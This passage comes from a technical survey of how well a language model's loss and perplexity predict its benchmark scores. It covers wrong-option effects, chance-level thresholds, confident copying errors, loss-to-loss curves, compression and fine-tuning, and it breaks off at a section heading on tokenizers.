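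The calculation with $p^{30}$ underestimates the chance of success on benchmarks such as GSM8K, where only the final number has to match. A 100-token solution with a probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability of about 0.003%, but the model may reach the right number by many other routes. The probability of the reference solution is therefore a lower limit on the chance of success. Schaeffer and colleagues, who used reference solutions to forecast pass rates, note that it is not obvious why the probability of one solution should track the pass rate so closely when many others are valid.

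Loss on reference solutions does not reliably separate models whose scores are all near zero. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and established their true order with 4,096 attempts per problem. Ranking the models by this loss gave a Kendall correlation of 0.33 with the true order, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the correlation was −0.05. These are severe tests, because the models in each set were almost equally good and did not all come from one family.

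An evaluator can check whether compounding is holding a score down by grouping the questions by answer length. If each token has a 0.95 chance of being correct, the success rate would be about 60% for 10-token answers, 36% for 20 and 21% for 30. A steady fall like this points to compounding, while a score that is equally low for short and long answers needs another explanation. Making more attempts per problem also makes a very low success rate easier to detect. A model that solves GSM8K problems 0.1% of the time will get about one of the 1,319 right in a single pass, which is indistinguishable from luck, but will give about 84 correct answers over 64 passes.

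### The wrong options count too

Suppose further training raises the probability a model gives the correct option on a multiple-choice question from 0.10 to 0.20, and the probability it gives a wrong option from 0.08 to 0.25. The loss on the correct option falls by one bit, from 3.3 to 2.3, but the model's answer changes from right to wrong because the wrong option is now more probable.

A model's loss on the correct option can easily fall without raising its score, because much of what a model learns makes all the options more likely. A model that has learned that a question about planets calls for the name of a planet will give more probability to both Mars and Venus. Choosing between them takes further knowledge, and the loss on the correct option does not show whether the model has it.

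Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much predictability this costs. They ran five families of models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the computation used to train each model in a family and the model's result on that question. They did this first for the log-probability of the correct option and then for each quantity on the way to accuracy. The decisive step replaces the probability of the correct option with its share of the probability given to all the options:

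$$p_{\text{share}} = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)}.$$

If the two remaining options in the example above stay at 0.01 each, the correct option's share of the total probability across the options falls from 0.50 to 0.43, even though its own probability doubles. The table gives rank correlations for ARC-Challenge. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the true value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others.

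| Result on each question | Depends on the wrong options | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct option | No | about 90% |
| Probability of the correct option | No | about 90% |
| Share of the probability given to all options | Yes | about 40% |
| Brier score | Yes | about the same |
| Accuracy | Yes | lower still |

Using the correct answer's probability instead of its logarithm changes nothing, because the models stay in the same order. The correlation with computation drops sharply when the calculation includes the wrong options. The Brier score is smooth, but using it does not restore that correlation. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same order of metrics, from most to least correlated with computation, in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic they checked.

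The last drop, to accuracy, occurs partly because accuracy on a single question is either 0 or 1, which limits the correlation. If only the last of a family's eight checkpoints gets a question right, the rank correlation is 0.58, even though accuracy never fell as computation increased. The fall from 90% to 40% is stronger evidence because both quantities are continuous and don't have this problem.

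Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these effects do not average out over a benchmark. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct option, so a rise on one question need not cancel a fall on another. The average probability of the wrong options doesn't help much in predicting the score either, because the result on each question depends on the most probable wrong option. The probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together, which suggests that a forecast could model both, though Schaeffer and colleagues did not attempt this. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

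This does not rule out two-step prediction. A curve fitted from answer BPB to accuracy takes in the average behaviour of the wrong options among the small models, and the forecast can succeed if the rivals go on behaving in the same way. To check, a developer can save the probability of every option and, for each question, calculate the margin

$$m = \ln p(\text{correct}) - \ln \max_i\, p(\text{wrong}_i).$$

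The model answers a question correctly when its margin $m$ is above zero. If answer BPB improves from one small model to the next while the typical margin stays the same, the models are learning what an answer looks like without learning which one is correct. The more questions have a margin near zero, the more a small change in the model could move the score.

### Scores that stay at chance

On some benchmarks, small models do no better than guessing however much their loss improves. In the best-known study of this pattern, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. They also did 28 smaller training runs, on models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters. All the models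 used the same data, tokenizer and basic design.

Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell, and the rank correlation between loss and score was as strong as −0.996 on TriviaQA and HellaSwag. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K, the Chinese exam collection C-Eval and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2 nats per token, and only then began to rise. In symbols, if $P$ is the score above chance and $\eta$ the threshold,

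$$P(L) = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ increases as the loss falls. Nothing in the scores above the threshold reveals the shape of $f$.

If the threshold came only from marking answers right or wrong, a continuous metric should remove it. Du and colleagues tried two such metrics on MMLU and C-Eval. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that this was not progress on the task, because a model can improve its Brier score without knowing more about the questions. On a four-option test with evenly distributed answers, a model that always chooses A with complete certainty averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. The models they tested scored better than 0.75 only after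 their loss passed the threshold.

A similar objection has been made to earlier work that found smooth improvement in the perplexity of correct answers. The perplexity of the wrong answers also fell, and the two began to separate only near the end of training. The disagreement about whether smoother metrics remove thresholds is therefore largely about which metric to use. Loss on the correct answer alone usually improves smoothly, while metrics that compare it with the wrong answers can stay flat. These comparative metrics are closer to what the benchmark measures.

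The threshold may partly reflect how the questions are asked. All 28 of the smaller runs scored near chance on MMLU, including models with a billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. Yet Bhagia and colleagues made their MMLU forecast from even smaller models, using answer text instead of option letters, which suits small models better. The format can't be the whole explanation, because Du and colleagues found no threshold on RACE, a reading test with a similar format. They suggest that RACE is easier because the passage contains the information needed to answer.

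Giving models hints also makes progress below the threshold measurable. When van Adrichem and colleagues showed the Delphi models GSM8K solutions with half the words hidden, every model trained with at least $9 \times 10^{18}$ operations scored above 7%, and accuracy rose with size. The smaller models had some of the relevant ability, but not enough to solve a whole problem without help.

A threshold of 2.2 is no use to a developer with a different tokenizer or different training data, because loss per token depends on both. But that developer's small models may also all lie on the flat part of the curve, which can be checked by comparing their scores with chance. Guessing on all 14,042 MMLU questions gives a score between 24.3% and 25.7% about 95% of the time, so a model that scores 27% is above chance. On a sample of 1,000 questions the range is about 22% to 28%, so a score of 27% could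 be due to guessing. If none of the small models is clearly above chance, a curve fitted to their scores can predict almost any score for a larger model. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted an ordinary sigmoid to the AIME scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, and it predicted close to 100% for the version with 32 billion parameters, which actually scored 12%.

### Confident mistakes

A long answer can be wrong in one place and still have an average loss close to zero. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that such answers must exist for a large class of models. They study a copying task, in which the model reads a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol, and then has to reproduce the string.

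Suppose there is an infinitely long string whose every opening stretch the model copies correctly, giving each correct bit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, with $\gamma$ below one half. The theorem says that, for any small number $\epsilon$ and every sufficiently large length $N$, there is another string of length $N$ that the model copies wrongly, even though its average loss on that string is below

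$$-\ln(1-\gamma) + \epsilon.$$

If the model assigns the first string a probability of 1, $\gamma$ is zero, and the average loss on the wrongly copied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

The proof relies on an earlier result by Pasten and colleagues (2025), that a model of this kind gives nearly the same output for two long inputs that differ in a small enough fraction of places. Suppose the model copies a long string confidently, and one bit of that string is then flipped. This changes only $1/N$ of the input, so for large $N$ the model's output hardly changes and it still writes out the original string. It gets the flipped bit wrong, but the loss from one error, divided by $N$, adds very little to the average. For example, suppose the string has 10,000 bits, and the model gives the correct value a probability of 0.9999 for 9,999 of them and 0.001 for the flipped one. The total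 loss is about 11.4 bits, or 0.001 bits per position, but an exact-match score would be zero.

The theorem covers decoder-only Transformers, the design behind most language models, if their position encoding meets a technical condition that most current methods satisfy. It also assumes that the model always writes the more probable bit and that no probability falls below some fixed minimum. With random sampling, the same problem appears if the model is confident enough to copy the first string reliably and the string is long enough. Veličković and colleagues tested copying on a string of zeros and on one that ended in a single 1. As the strings got longer, the losses on the two converged, while the chance of copying the second correctly collapsed. They saw this expected pattern in a small Transformer trained to copy and, with more noise, in Gemma 3 4B.

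The theorem shows that such failures exist, but not how common they are in ordinary text. It also compares two inputs to one model, while a forecaster usually wants to compare two models. Because average loss can hide an error on a single token, an evaluator should look at the loss on that token, and at exact accuracy as inputs get longer, for tasks in which one token matters, such as copying an account number from a long document.

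Loss can also put two models in the wrong order when there is only one token to predict. Veličković and colleagues consider a two-way choice in which a model has accuracy $a$ and always gives its chosen answer the same probability, $1-\gamma$. Its average loss is

$$L = -a \ln(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\ln\gamma.$$

Here are three invented models:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
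| A | 80% | 0.80 | 0.500 |
| B | 85% | 0.99 | 0.699 |
| C | 90% | 0.60 | 0.551 |

Model A is the least accurate but has the lowest loss. Model B makes fewer mistakes than A, but each one adds 4.6 nats to its total loss because B gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.01. Model C has a higher loss than A because it gives the correct answer too little probability even when it chooses it.

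Setting the losses of two models equal gives the accuracy $a'$ that a model with confidence $1-\gamma'$ needs to match an existing loss $L$:

$$a' = \frac{L + \ln\gamma'}{\ln\gamma' - \ln(1-\gamma')}.$$

The accuracy a new model needs to match an old model's loss, plotted against confidence, forms a curve of equal perplexity. A new model below the curve has a higher loss than the old one, even if it is more accurate. To match A at a confidence of 0.99, a model needs an accuracy of 89.3%, and the required accuracy approaches 100% as confidence approaches certainty. A less accurate model can also have a lower loss. At a confidence of 0.80, a model needs an accuracy of only 76.3% to match C, so one that is right 77% of the time would have a lower loss than C, which is right 90% of the time.

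Real models are more confident about some answers than others, so Veličković and colleagues also measured how loss and accuracy moved together during training. They trained a Transformer to determine whether a string of up to 16 bits has an odd or even number of ones, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the highest losses. The experiment used a single small model on an artificial task, but it suggests that loss is most likely to be misleading when the test differs from the training data.

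For any given accuracy, the loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy, as it does for invented model A. If B's confidence fell to 0.85 and C's rose to 0.90, their losses would be 0.423 and 0.325, and the three models' order by loss would match their order by accuracy. An evaluator can make this adjustment by dividing a model's raw scores by a constant before the softmax, which changes its confidence but not its choice of answer. The best constant for each model can be chosen on a separate set of questions. If the models' order by loss then changes, the original difference in loss was at least partly due to confidence.

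### How often a simple curve fits

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how many tasks follow a simple trend in practice. They trained no models of their own. Most of their analysis uses the published results of Gadre and colleagues on 46 tasks, and they sorted the tasks by the shape of the relation between loss and score:

- predictable, where a straight line fits after a simple transformation of the loss
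- inverse, where the score gets worse as the loss falls
- nonmonotonic, where it changes direction
- noisy
- trendless
- breakthrough, where it stays flat and then rises along an S-shaped curve

Only 18 tasks, or 39%, were predictable. This figure depends on what counts as predictable, though it is sometimes taken as the success rate of forecasting from loss. A straight line does not fit a breakthrough task, but a sigmoid can if some of the small models are already on the rising part of the curve. The models were also small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and some trendless tasks may have been too hard for them. Testing larger models could change which group a task belongs to.

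The groups also changed with the experimental setup. Lourie and colleagues measured the loss of 200 *DataDecide* checkpoints on C4, for which Gadre and colleagues had already published losses, and compared the tasks the two projects shared. The trend for CommonsenseQA changed direction in the results of Gadre and colleagues but was clean in *DataDecide*, where the questions had a different number of options. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in *DataDecide* because the models' losses were too close together, but the trend was visible over the wider range of losses in the other project. Lourie and colleagues left Social IQa out of the analysis because an early version of the evaluation software had the wrong answers for it.

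They acknowledge that the two projects may share biases they have missed. They also limit their conclusion to current practice, and expect that better measurement and fitting methods could make forecasts more reliable. Krajewski and colleagues later introduced one such method, which fits accuracy directly to computation. The 39% figure is good evidence that a developer can't assume a new task will follow a trend, but weak evidence of how many tasks no method could predict.

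Some of the noise comes from comparing models that are too similar. In *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026), two versions of a 130-million-parameter model differed by 0.017 in validation loss. One was better on four tasks and the other on three, and their average accuracies were 41.7% and 42.0%. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which used 150-million-parameter models, the run with the lowest loss came second in average accuracy, and a difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only one or two points of accuracy. The standard error at these scores is about 1.6 points on a test of 1,000 questions. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also found considerable variation between checkpoints on single tasks, so comparing a gain with that variation is another way to check whether it is real.

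Lourie and colleagues recommend plotting the results for each task and checking the fitted curve's errors before relying on it. If the errors are mostly positive at both ends and negative in the middle, or the reverse, the curve has the wrong shape. If they are much larger than the sampling error expected for that number of questions, something else is also affecting the score. If the plot is flat over a narrow range of losses, as with BoolQ, researchers need to test smaller or larger models before concluding that there is no trend.

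Once a training run is under way, its earlier scores may predict its later scores better than its loss does. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on the histories of 144 training runs to predict accuracy over the rest of a run from its first 20%. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for sigmoids from loss to accuracy, even though the sigmoids were given the true future loss. About 90% of the improvement came from using past scores and a more flexible curve. Adding the average loss to the past scores did not help, but adding the losses on individual tokens accounted for the remaining 10%. Part of the sigmoids' error came from applying them to model families they had not been fitted to, where they did about four times worse, so the gap should be smaller for a developer who keeps to one recipe. BoolQ remained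 difficult for both methods, with average errors of 5.3 points for the network and 6.5 for the sigmoid.

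## When models differ in training data, architecture or later changes

Forecasts from small models work best when all the models share the same recipe. Developers also want to apply these forecasts to new training data or a new architecture, and most models are fine-tuned or compressed before anyone uses them. BPB still predicts scores well after some of these changes, but not all.

### From one loss to another

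A loss-to-loss relation is a fitted curve that links a model's loss on one kind of text to its loss on another. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on six datasets, from web pages to computer code. Among models trained on the same dataset, the loss on a test set followed a shifted power law:

$$T - T_{\min} = K\,(L - L_{\min})^{\kappa}.$$

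Here $L$ is the loss on the training data and $T$ is the loss on the test set. $L_{\min}$ is the loss that even an unlimited model would have on its training data, and $T_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that models trained on that data could reach on the test set. Both minimums come from separate fits of loss against model size and data, which leaves only $K$ and $\kappa$ to fit.

The formula follows if the training loss approaches its floor as $C^{-p}$ and the test loss approaches its own floor as $C^{-q}$, where $C$ is computation. Eliminating $C$ then gives a power law with $\kappa = q/p$. Returns diminish when $\kappa$ is above 1, as they did when models trained on ordinary language were tested on code. They increase when $\kappa$ is below 1, as on the answers to ARC-Easy. With $K = 1$ and $\kappa = 1.13$, cutting the training loss by 0.01 lowers the test loss by about 0.011 when the training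 loss is 1 above its floor, but by only 0.008 when it is 0.1 above. With $\kappa = 0.88$, the same cut lowers the test loss by about 0.009 at the first point and 0.012 at the second.

A similar formula links the losses of two models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens from different datasets, so researchers can assess a new dataset by training only a few more models. Brandfonbrener and colleagues already had many models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages. With only eight more, trained on the mathematical collection ProofPile-2, they predicted losses on that collection almost as well as a conventional fit to 88 models. The curves also extrapolated well to models trained with 20 times as much computation. Predictions were noisier when the researchers compared the benchmark losses of models trained on different data.

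These are all forecasts of loss, and converting loss into a benchmark score is a separate step. One of the models in the next study never scored above chance on ARC-Challenge, even though a shifted power law fit its loss on the correct answers well.

### What moves the curve

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked which choices change the relation. They trained models with two very different architectures, Llama and Mamba. Llama is a Transformer, which looks back at every earlier token, while Mamba carries forward a running summary of the text. They varied the training data, tokenizer, width, depth, context length and optimizer settings. They analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints, including public models with up to 20 billion parameters, and measured loss on general text and on the correct answers to nine benchmarks.

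The shifted power law fitted well throughout, except for some models with high losses, mostly from early in training. To compare the curves, the researchers measured the area between the baseline curve and the curve after each change, over a range of 0 to 2 BPB:

| What changed | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Training data | 0.22 |
| Architecture | 0.02 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
| Context length | 0.02 |
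| Optimizer settings | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | 0.01 |

Changing the data moved the curve by about 0.11 BPB on average, compared with about 0.01 or less for every other change. The tokenizer result is the most disputed because other comparisons have found larger effects.

The table illustrates the difference with four models of about 420 million parameters, each after about 8 billion tokens of training. General loss is the average over five collections of text, and answer loss is the average over five benchmarks.

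| Model and training data | General loss | Answer loss | MMLU answers | HellaSwag answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| Llama, C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |

The two Llama models have the same general loss, but the one trained on educational pages has a far lower loss on MMLU answers. The one trained on C4, a broader sample of the web, is slightly better on HellaSwag. Changing the architecture but not the data makes much less difference.

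Equal loss implies similar benchmark scores only if the models were trained on the same data. The loss of each model on its own training text is also a poor basis for comparing datasets. A Llama model trained on The Pile, a mixture of books, code, papers and web pages, had a loss of 2.75 on text from that collection, while the FineWeb-Edu model had a loss of 2.90 on its own. But the Pile model's answer loss was worse, at 4.68 against 4.04.

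"The same data" must be read fairly strictly, because even removing duplicates from The Pile shifted the curve a little. The rule is also less exact for single benchmarks. Mamba and Llama both reached a loss of 2.90 on FineWeb-Edu text, but their losses on ARC-Easy answers were 5.27 and 5.73. Some public models deviated from the expected curve despite having the same data and architecture. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect weight tying, in which a model uses the same parameters to represent the tokens it reads and to predict the next one, but they did not test this.

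### Earlier evidence against equal loss

Two older studies found that models with similar losses could differ considerably in ability. In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) trained more than 200 encoder-decoder Transformers, in which one part reads the input and another writes the output. The models had 5 million to 30 billion parameters and varied in shape as well as size. Pretraining loss depended strongly on size and only weakly on shape. After the models were fine-tuned on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the strong relation between size and performance largely disappeared.

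In one pair of models that Tay and colleagues compared, the one with 12 large layers had better perplexity, but the one with 32 smaller layers scored 1.4 to 3.4 points higher on three groups of tasks. They accept that a tiny model will not beat a huge one, whatever its shape. But they argue that developers usually choose between models of similar size, and among those, the model with better perplexity can do worse on the tasks.

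In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) used artificial languages for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained one Transformer normally and another with an added objective designed to make it less useful without raising its loss. The losses were 3.204 and 3.206, close to the minimum of 3.196. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure. It was right 89.9% of the time with the normal model and 83.1% with the other. A classifier trained on a lookup table of the true probabilities, which had the lowest possible loss, reached only 71.2%.

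Their explanation was flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. They measured it by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each parameter:

$$\operatorname{Tr}(H) = \sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta_i^2}.$$

At a minimum of the loss, adding independent random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to every parameter raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 \operatorname{Tr}(H)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, so a smaller trace means a flatter minimum. On another task, the normal model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the spoiled one had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Liu and colleagues also proved, under some assumptions, that ordinary training drifts towards flatter minima even after the loss stops falling. Text is never fully predictable, so each new batch keeps moving the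 parameters.

Later results are compatible with these studies because the two measured different things. Two models that assign the same probabilities to every continuation give the same answers when prompted, even if their internal representations differ. Liu and colleagues found differences only when they trained a classifier on the models' representations, and Tay and colleagues fine-tuned their models before testing them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did no further training, so their evidence supports the equal-loss rule for base models but leaves open whether models with equal loss respond equally well to fine-tuning.

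Later evidence on flatness is mixed. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that flatness did not reliably improve forecasts of task quality among fine-tuned models with the same loss. However, they measured flatness after fine-tuning, whereas Liu and colleagues measured it before, so the result is stronger evidence against flatness as a general sign of quality than against the original explanation.

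### Tuning small models before comparing them

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues use the equal-loss rule, which they call the perplexity-capability correspondence, to choose between architectures when the training data stay fixed. A researcher can choose the architecture that reaches any given loss with the least compute, without forecasting benchmark scores.

Poor tuning can hide which architecture that is. Small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, settings such as learning rate that a developer chooses before training. Lourie and colleagues tried random combinations of settings on models with 4 to 34 million parameters. With 4 combinations per size, the best losses showed no scaling law. With 16, they were still too noisy to fit, and with 64, a law was visible but extrapolated poorly. It accurately predicted the losses of larger models only with 256 combinations.

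At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries have about a 28% chance of finding such a combination for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. A developer who tests only four combinations at each size will often make the small models look worse than they are, which exaggerates the benefit of size. Testing so few can also favour an architecture merely because it is easier to tune.

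The extra runs take little compute because the models are small. If data grow in proportion to parameters, one run with a billion parameters takes about as much compute as 65,000 runs with 4 million.

Lourie and colleagues used the method to compare Transformers that normalise their internal values before each processing step with ones that do so after. Both versions followed the same trend of accuracy against loss on several easy benchmarks, as the equal-loss rule predicts. Normalising first gave lower losses over the sizes they tested and was easier to tune. Beyond those sizes, which version was better depended on whether they assumed that both had the same minimum loss. The two designs are closely related, so this test is less demanding than comparing Llama with Mamba.

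### Compressing a finished model

Perplexity can wrongly rank compressed versions of a model even though they share its training data. Developers compress models by quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, or by pruning, which removes some parameters. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) applied six compression methods to the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and tested the compressed models on financial tasks. The first four compressed versions in the table are quantized and the last two are pruned.

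| Version | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Classification score | Numerical questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 7.22 | 65.4 | 62.7 |
| SmoothQuant | 7.33 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| GPTQ | 7.49 | 64.7 | 57.2 |
| AWQ | 7.62 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| RTN | 7.96 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| SparseGPT | 9.57 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Wanda | 18.17 | 46.5 | 21.9 |

Ranking the compressed versions by perplexity gave the correct order on classification but not on numerical questions. GPTQ had better perplexity than AWQ, raising loss by 0.037 nats per token compared with 0.054, but it lowered accuracy on the numerical questions by 5.5 points compared with 1.7. More than half of that 3.8-point gap comes from one of the four tests, FinQA, which requires several steps of calculation from financial reports. Perplexity also showed the severe damage from pruning, so it is still useful for rejecting very bad versions.

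Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) report a more extreme case in *Saying, Not Knowing*. They asked quantized models to define 429 rare English words and use each in a sentence. At about 2.6 bits per parameter, perplexity rose by 44.7% in one model and 47.6% in another, but the first lost 3.6% of the definitions it had previously got right, while the second lost 43.6%. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often kept using words they could no longer define. Asked about "dirge", one such model replied that it was not a recognised English word, but still used it in fluent sentences. Quantization to about 4 bits in the commonly used Q4_K_M format did little harm to models with at least a billion parameters.

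A small rise in BPB on general text is weak evidence that a compressed model has retained a particular skill, so an evaluator choosing between compressed versions should test each one on the intended task.

### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

Supervised fine-tuning trains a base model further on example answers, often to make it follow instructions. A base model with lower pretraining loss is usually a better starting point, but Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found an exception in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B from different stages of pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on ARC than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint.

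To find out why, they trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to their parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its loss. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Early in pretraining, the base model improves faster than this sensitivity grows, so the loss after adding noise or fine-tuning falls. Later the sensitivity grows faster, and that loss rises again.

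Using small models also removed a confounder, because the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run and so differed in learning rate as well as length of training. Springer and colleagues did not see the decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the decline may be limited to models trained on very many tokens for their size.

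The learning rate may be part of the cause. Developers usually reduce it towards the end of pretraining because this lowers the final loss. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the usual schedules with a constant learning rate, using the same data and architecture. The table shows how the constant rate compared with the best result from any of the usual schedules:

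| Model size | Pretraining loss | Base model's benchmark average | Average after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.071 higher | 1.7 points lower | 0.3 points higher |
| 8 billion | 0.127 higher | 0.8 points lower | 1.1 points higher |

The constant rate's higher loss correctly predicted a worse base model, but the ranking reversed after fine-tuning. The 0.3-point gain is too small to be strong evidence on its own. The larger model gives better evidence, especially in a second experiment that added a stage of training on selected data. In that experiment, the schedule with the lowest loss scored 2.5 points lower than the constant rate after fine-tuning.

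Yano and colleagues also found that the constant rate led to flatter minima, which fits the explanation Liu and colleagues gave in 2022. It is harder to show that reducing the learning rate causes sharper minima. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes a test that continued pretraining a 3-billion-parameter model with and without a reduction, but 2,000 steps were probably too few for a reliable answer.

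Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, can produce a similar reversal. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that stronger weight decay could make a base model worse but improve its performance after fine-tuning. So even if optimizer settings have little effect on the relation between loss and base-model performance, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues found, they may still affect how well a model learns something new.

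### Forecasting scores after fine-tuning

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a base model's perplexity predicts its score after fine-tuning. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, they made 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned each on three kinds of task: common-sense reasoning, answering questions from supplied documents, and answering questions from memory. Across all pairs of variants, the one with lower perplexity did better after fine-tuning only 33 to 38% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

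Perplexity picked the wrong variant so consistently that it must have been tracking a real difference between them. The variants differed in their data and in their training objective. Some learned to predict the next token, and others learned to fill in missing stretches of text (span corruption). Ordinary perplexity favours models trained on next-token prediction, whether or not they are easier to fine-tune. When Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on missing stretches instead, it picked the better variant in 61 to 70% of pairs. The worse-than-chance result is therefore weak evidence about how well perplexity would work for a developer who uses next-token prediction throughout.

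Testing the base models on the document questions, with five worked examples in the prompt, was a better guide overall and picked the right variant in 70 to 77% of pairs across the three kinds of task. A classifier that combined all the measures did about as well on the document questions and better on the other two, but still got about a quarter of pairs wrong. It was least accurate on pairs whose final scores were close.

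Loss is more useful once fine-tuning has started. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama models on four sets of business data and measured their loss on held-out examples. For a given model, dataset and fine-tuning method, lower loss generally went with better answers, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. The relation did not hold across model families. Loss was also not comparable between datasets, because it depended heavily on answer length in tokens.

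### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts by rewarding the successful ones. If the model almost never produces a correct answer, there is little to reward. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, therefore argue that average loss matters less than coverage, which depends on how often good answers have a reasonable chance of appearing. For $N$ attempts, they define the coverage profile as

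$$\operatorname{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)} \geq N\right],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer drawn from the data distribution $\pi$, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the model. It is the share of answers that the model makes at least $N$ times less likely than the data do, so lower is better.

Average loss alone cannot show which of two models will solve more questions, because that can depend on the number of attempts allowed. In an invented example, every question has one correct answer. Model A always gives that answer a probability of 1/256, which is a loss of 8 bits. Model B gives it 1/16 on half the questions and 1/65,536 on the rest, for an average loss of 10 bits. With 64 attempts per question, A solves about 22% of the questions and B about 49%, despite B's higher loss. With 4,096 attempts, A solves nearly all of them and B about 53%.

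Loss does set a limit on how bad coverage can be. If $D$ is the model's average excess loss over a whole answer, in nats, compared with a perfect model of the data, then for $N \geq e$

$$\operatorname{Cov}_N \leq \frac{D}{\ln(N/e)}.$$

$D$ usually grows with the length of the answer, which weakens the limit. An excess of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, and the limit then gives no information until $N$ passes about 60,000. Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary next-token training can achieve good coverage much sooner than this suggests. In their experiments on finding paths through graphs, the excess loss grew in proportion to length, but coverage did not get worse.

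In the same experiments, excess loss kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For small numbers of attempts, the two measures predicted about equally well whether at least one attempt would succeed. For large numbers, coverage was the better predictor, and the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not the best choice. Computing coverage exactly requires the true probabilities of the data, which are unknown for ordinary text, but a developer can assess the same property by sampling many answers from each checkpoint and counting the problems solved at least once.

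This is indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because the experiments measured success over repeated attempts on an artificial task. The link relies on earlier studies in which a base model's success over many attempts strongly predicted its performance after reinforcement learning.

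## When models differ in their tokenizer

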